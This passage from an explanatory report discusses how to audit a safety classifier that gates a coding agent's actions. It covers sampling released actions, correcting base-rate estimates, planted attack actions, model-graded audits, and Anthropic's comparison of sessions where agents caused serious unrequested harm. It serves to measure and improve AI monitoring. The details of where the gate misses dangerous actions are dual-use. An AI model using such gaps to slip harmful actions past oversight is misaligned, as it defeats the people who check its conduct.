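Misses are about 18 times as frequent in the released group. This ratio is rough because it comes from about nine misses among 52 actions, but it is plausible because the classifier had identified the danger in most of the misses Anthropic examined.

If the team reviews 1,000 released actions, it can expect to find 1.3 misses, compared with 0.17 in a random audit of the same size. Reviewing released actions is therefore the better use of reviewers' time when the goal is to collect examples for improving the gate.

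To estimate the total number of misses, the team has to sample both groups and weight the results back to the groups' real sizes. If group *h* contains *N*_h actions, and the team reviews *n*_h of them and finds *k*_h misses, then:

estimated misses = sum over groups of *N*_h × *k*_h / *n*_h

Suppose the team reviews 800 released actions and 200 that were never flagged. Each miss represents about 10 misses in the first sample and about 457 in the second. Nearly 99% of the time, the sample of 200 contains no miss, so the estimate leaves out the 6.6 misses among never-flagged actions. In the remaining cases, a single miss raises the estimated total above 450 and lowers estimated recall to about 15%. The estimator is correct on average, but any one audit will probably give a miss count that is too low or far too high.

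This audit is less precise than a random one. The standard error of the estimated number of misses is 56 with the 800/200 split and 41 with a random sample of 1,000. When misses are rare, the most precise split samples each group at a rate proportional to the square root of its density of misses. With an 18-fold difference in density, that means sampling the released group about four times as heavily, or roughly 270 released actions and 730 others. The standard error falls to 34, which is still twice the true number of misses.

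Concentrating on the released group lowers the upper limit on misses even less. If the team reviewed all 8,100 released actions and found all 10 misses there, then reviewed 1,000 of the others and found none, the others could still contain about 270 misses. The lower limit on recall would be 23%, barely above the 22% from 1,000 random labels. A random audit of 9,100 actions would find one or two misses on average. If it found one, the lower limit on recall would be about 62%.

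Numerical scores allow finer sampling than two groups. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide a classifier's decisions into groups and, within each group, sample more often where a score such as the classifier's uncertainty suggests an error. If a decision was ten times as likely as usual to be sampled, an error in it counts as a tenth of an error. On a set of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 900 random ones.

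The gain depends on how well the score predicts errors. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score without groups did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the groups made it better. A gate's misses may be especially hard to predict, since some are actions that the gate confidently judged safe. Misses are also rarer than the errors in these experiments, where the lowest error rate was 0.44%, about 26 times the share of misses among allowed actions in the running example.

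### Estimating the base rate from blocks

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen proposed correcting the share of positive results for the test's known error rates. With a gate's block rate in place of positive results, the estimator is:

base rate = (block rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

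The numerator subtracts the block rate expected if every action were safe, and the denominator adjusts for misses. In the running example, the formula gives (0.483% − 0.4%) / (83% − 0.4%) = 0.1%, the correct value.

The estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, because most blocks are false positives. The estimated base rate is 0.23% at the lower end of that rate's confidence interval (0.29%) and negative at the upper end (0.54%). Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, note that such impossible results mean the assumed error rates can't be right for the data. In their HIV testing example, the correction changed a prevalence of 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

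If the team reviews the blocks, its estimate of misses no longer depends on the false-positive rate. Suppose it confirms that 83 blocks were correct. It can then estimate the total number of unsafe actions by dividing 83 by the recall from a separate test. With the 9% to 30% interval for auto mode's miss rate, the estimate is 91 to 119 unsafe actions among the 100,000, of which the gate missed 8 to 36. This range is much narrower than any audit of 1,000 actions could give, but it assumes that the gate's recall in real use matches its recall on 52 actions from Anthropic's own staff, which is what an audit would check. With the 19% recall from Ji and colleagues' stress test, the same 83 blocks would imply about 350 misses.

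The method cannot produce an estimate if the gate never responds to the problem being measured. In Zhang and colleagues' study of the ordering agent, the automated gate failed none of 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, so its recall for other defects was effectively zero. This made the estimator's denominator zero as well, and the absence of failures did not show how common defects were.

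### Planted actions

A team can get a steady supply of unsafe actions by planting known dangerous ones in records of real work. It sends each planted action to the gate and notes the verdict, without running the action. With about 220 independent planted actions, the team could measure a recall of 83% to within 5 percentage points. Repeating the test every month could also show whether an update to the gate had made recall worse.

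A team can't estimate the base rate from planted actions, because it decides how many to plant. Planted actions also measure recall only on actions like them. Anthropic described Apollo Research's synthetic attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and warned against treating auto mode's 7% miss rate on them as its miss rate on real traffic. The real rate could be higher, because an agent's honest mistakes are harder to catch than obvious attacks, or lower, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

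Copying real misses and near-misses, with small changes, would make the planted actions more realistic. They would still leave out any kind of miss that nobody had noticed, so a random audit remains useful even if it finds very few misses.

### Model-graded audits

A language model can grade every allowed action, which would be too much work for a human team. If a grader flagged 90% of the gate's misses and 0.5% of safe actions, it would flag about 15 misses and 498 safe actions. People could then find those 15 misses by checking all 513 flagged actions, which is about half the work of the random audit that would probably find none.

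The confirmed misses are a minimum, so recall is at most 83/98, or 85%. The grader may have overlooked others, particularly if it resembles the gate and makes the same mistakes. To find out, the team would have to sample actions that both the gate and the grader passed. Finding no misses in 1,000 of those would again not rule out about 300 overall.

Estimating misses from the grader's flags without checking them is riskier. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to model judges, using error rates measured on human-labeled examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge barely separates the two classes. When misses are rare, it is unstable even for a good judge. If the team believed the grader's false-positive rate was 0.4% when it was 0.5%, the team would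 estimate about 128 misses instead of 17.

### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

In a model-graded audit of real use, Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions dated from May and June 2026 and came only from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. Anthropic reports that manual sessions also did worse at every other severity level it tested.

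These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not base rates across all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode. If the pipeline flagged 1% of both, serious harm would appear in 63 manual sessions and 24 auto mode sessions. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions, the counts would be 63 and 72, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report the share flagged in each mode. The comparison also has a verification problem, because both groups leave out harmful sessions that the pipeline never flagged.

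The effect of this selection depends on what triggers a flag. If the pipeline flags dangerous attempts whether or not they succeed, the percentages show how often such attempts led to harm, which is close to what a comparison of approval methods should measure. If it also flags many harmless auto mode sessions, for instance because they contain false blocks, the 2.4% is too low to compare fairly with the 6.3%.

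Users' choice of mode could also explain part of the gap. Auto mode was not yet the default in May and June, so the people using it had chosen it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all coding but switches back to interactive approval for work that affects other teams. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work where a mistake does serious harm.

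Suppose the two modes are equally safe, and serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions involving sensitive work and 2% of those involving routine work. If 54% of manual sessions and 5% of auto mode sessions involved sensitive work, the overall rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, the same as Anthropic found. The difference in work would have to be very large to explain the whole gap, but a smaller difference could explain some of it.

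According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an Anthropic study found that experienced users rely more on automatic approval and also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. These habits could make auto mode sessions look safer for reasons unrelated to the classifier. But people may also leave auto mode running on longer tasks, which would make it look worse by giving the agent more chances to do harm in each session.

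The result agrees with Anthropic's planted-command experiment and is reasonable evidence that auto mode does better than typical manual approval, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Comparing sessions with similar tasks and users would reduce the confounding. Assigning the mode at random and grading a random sample of all sessions would also account for unrecorded differences, but the sample would have to be very large if serious harm is rare.
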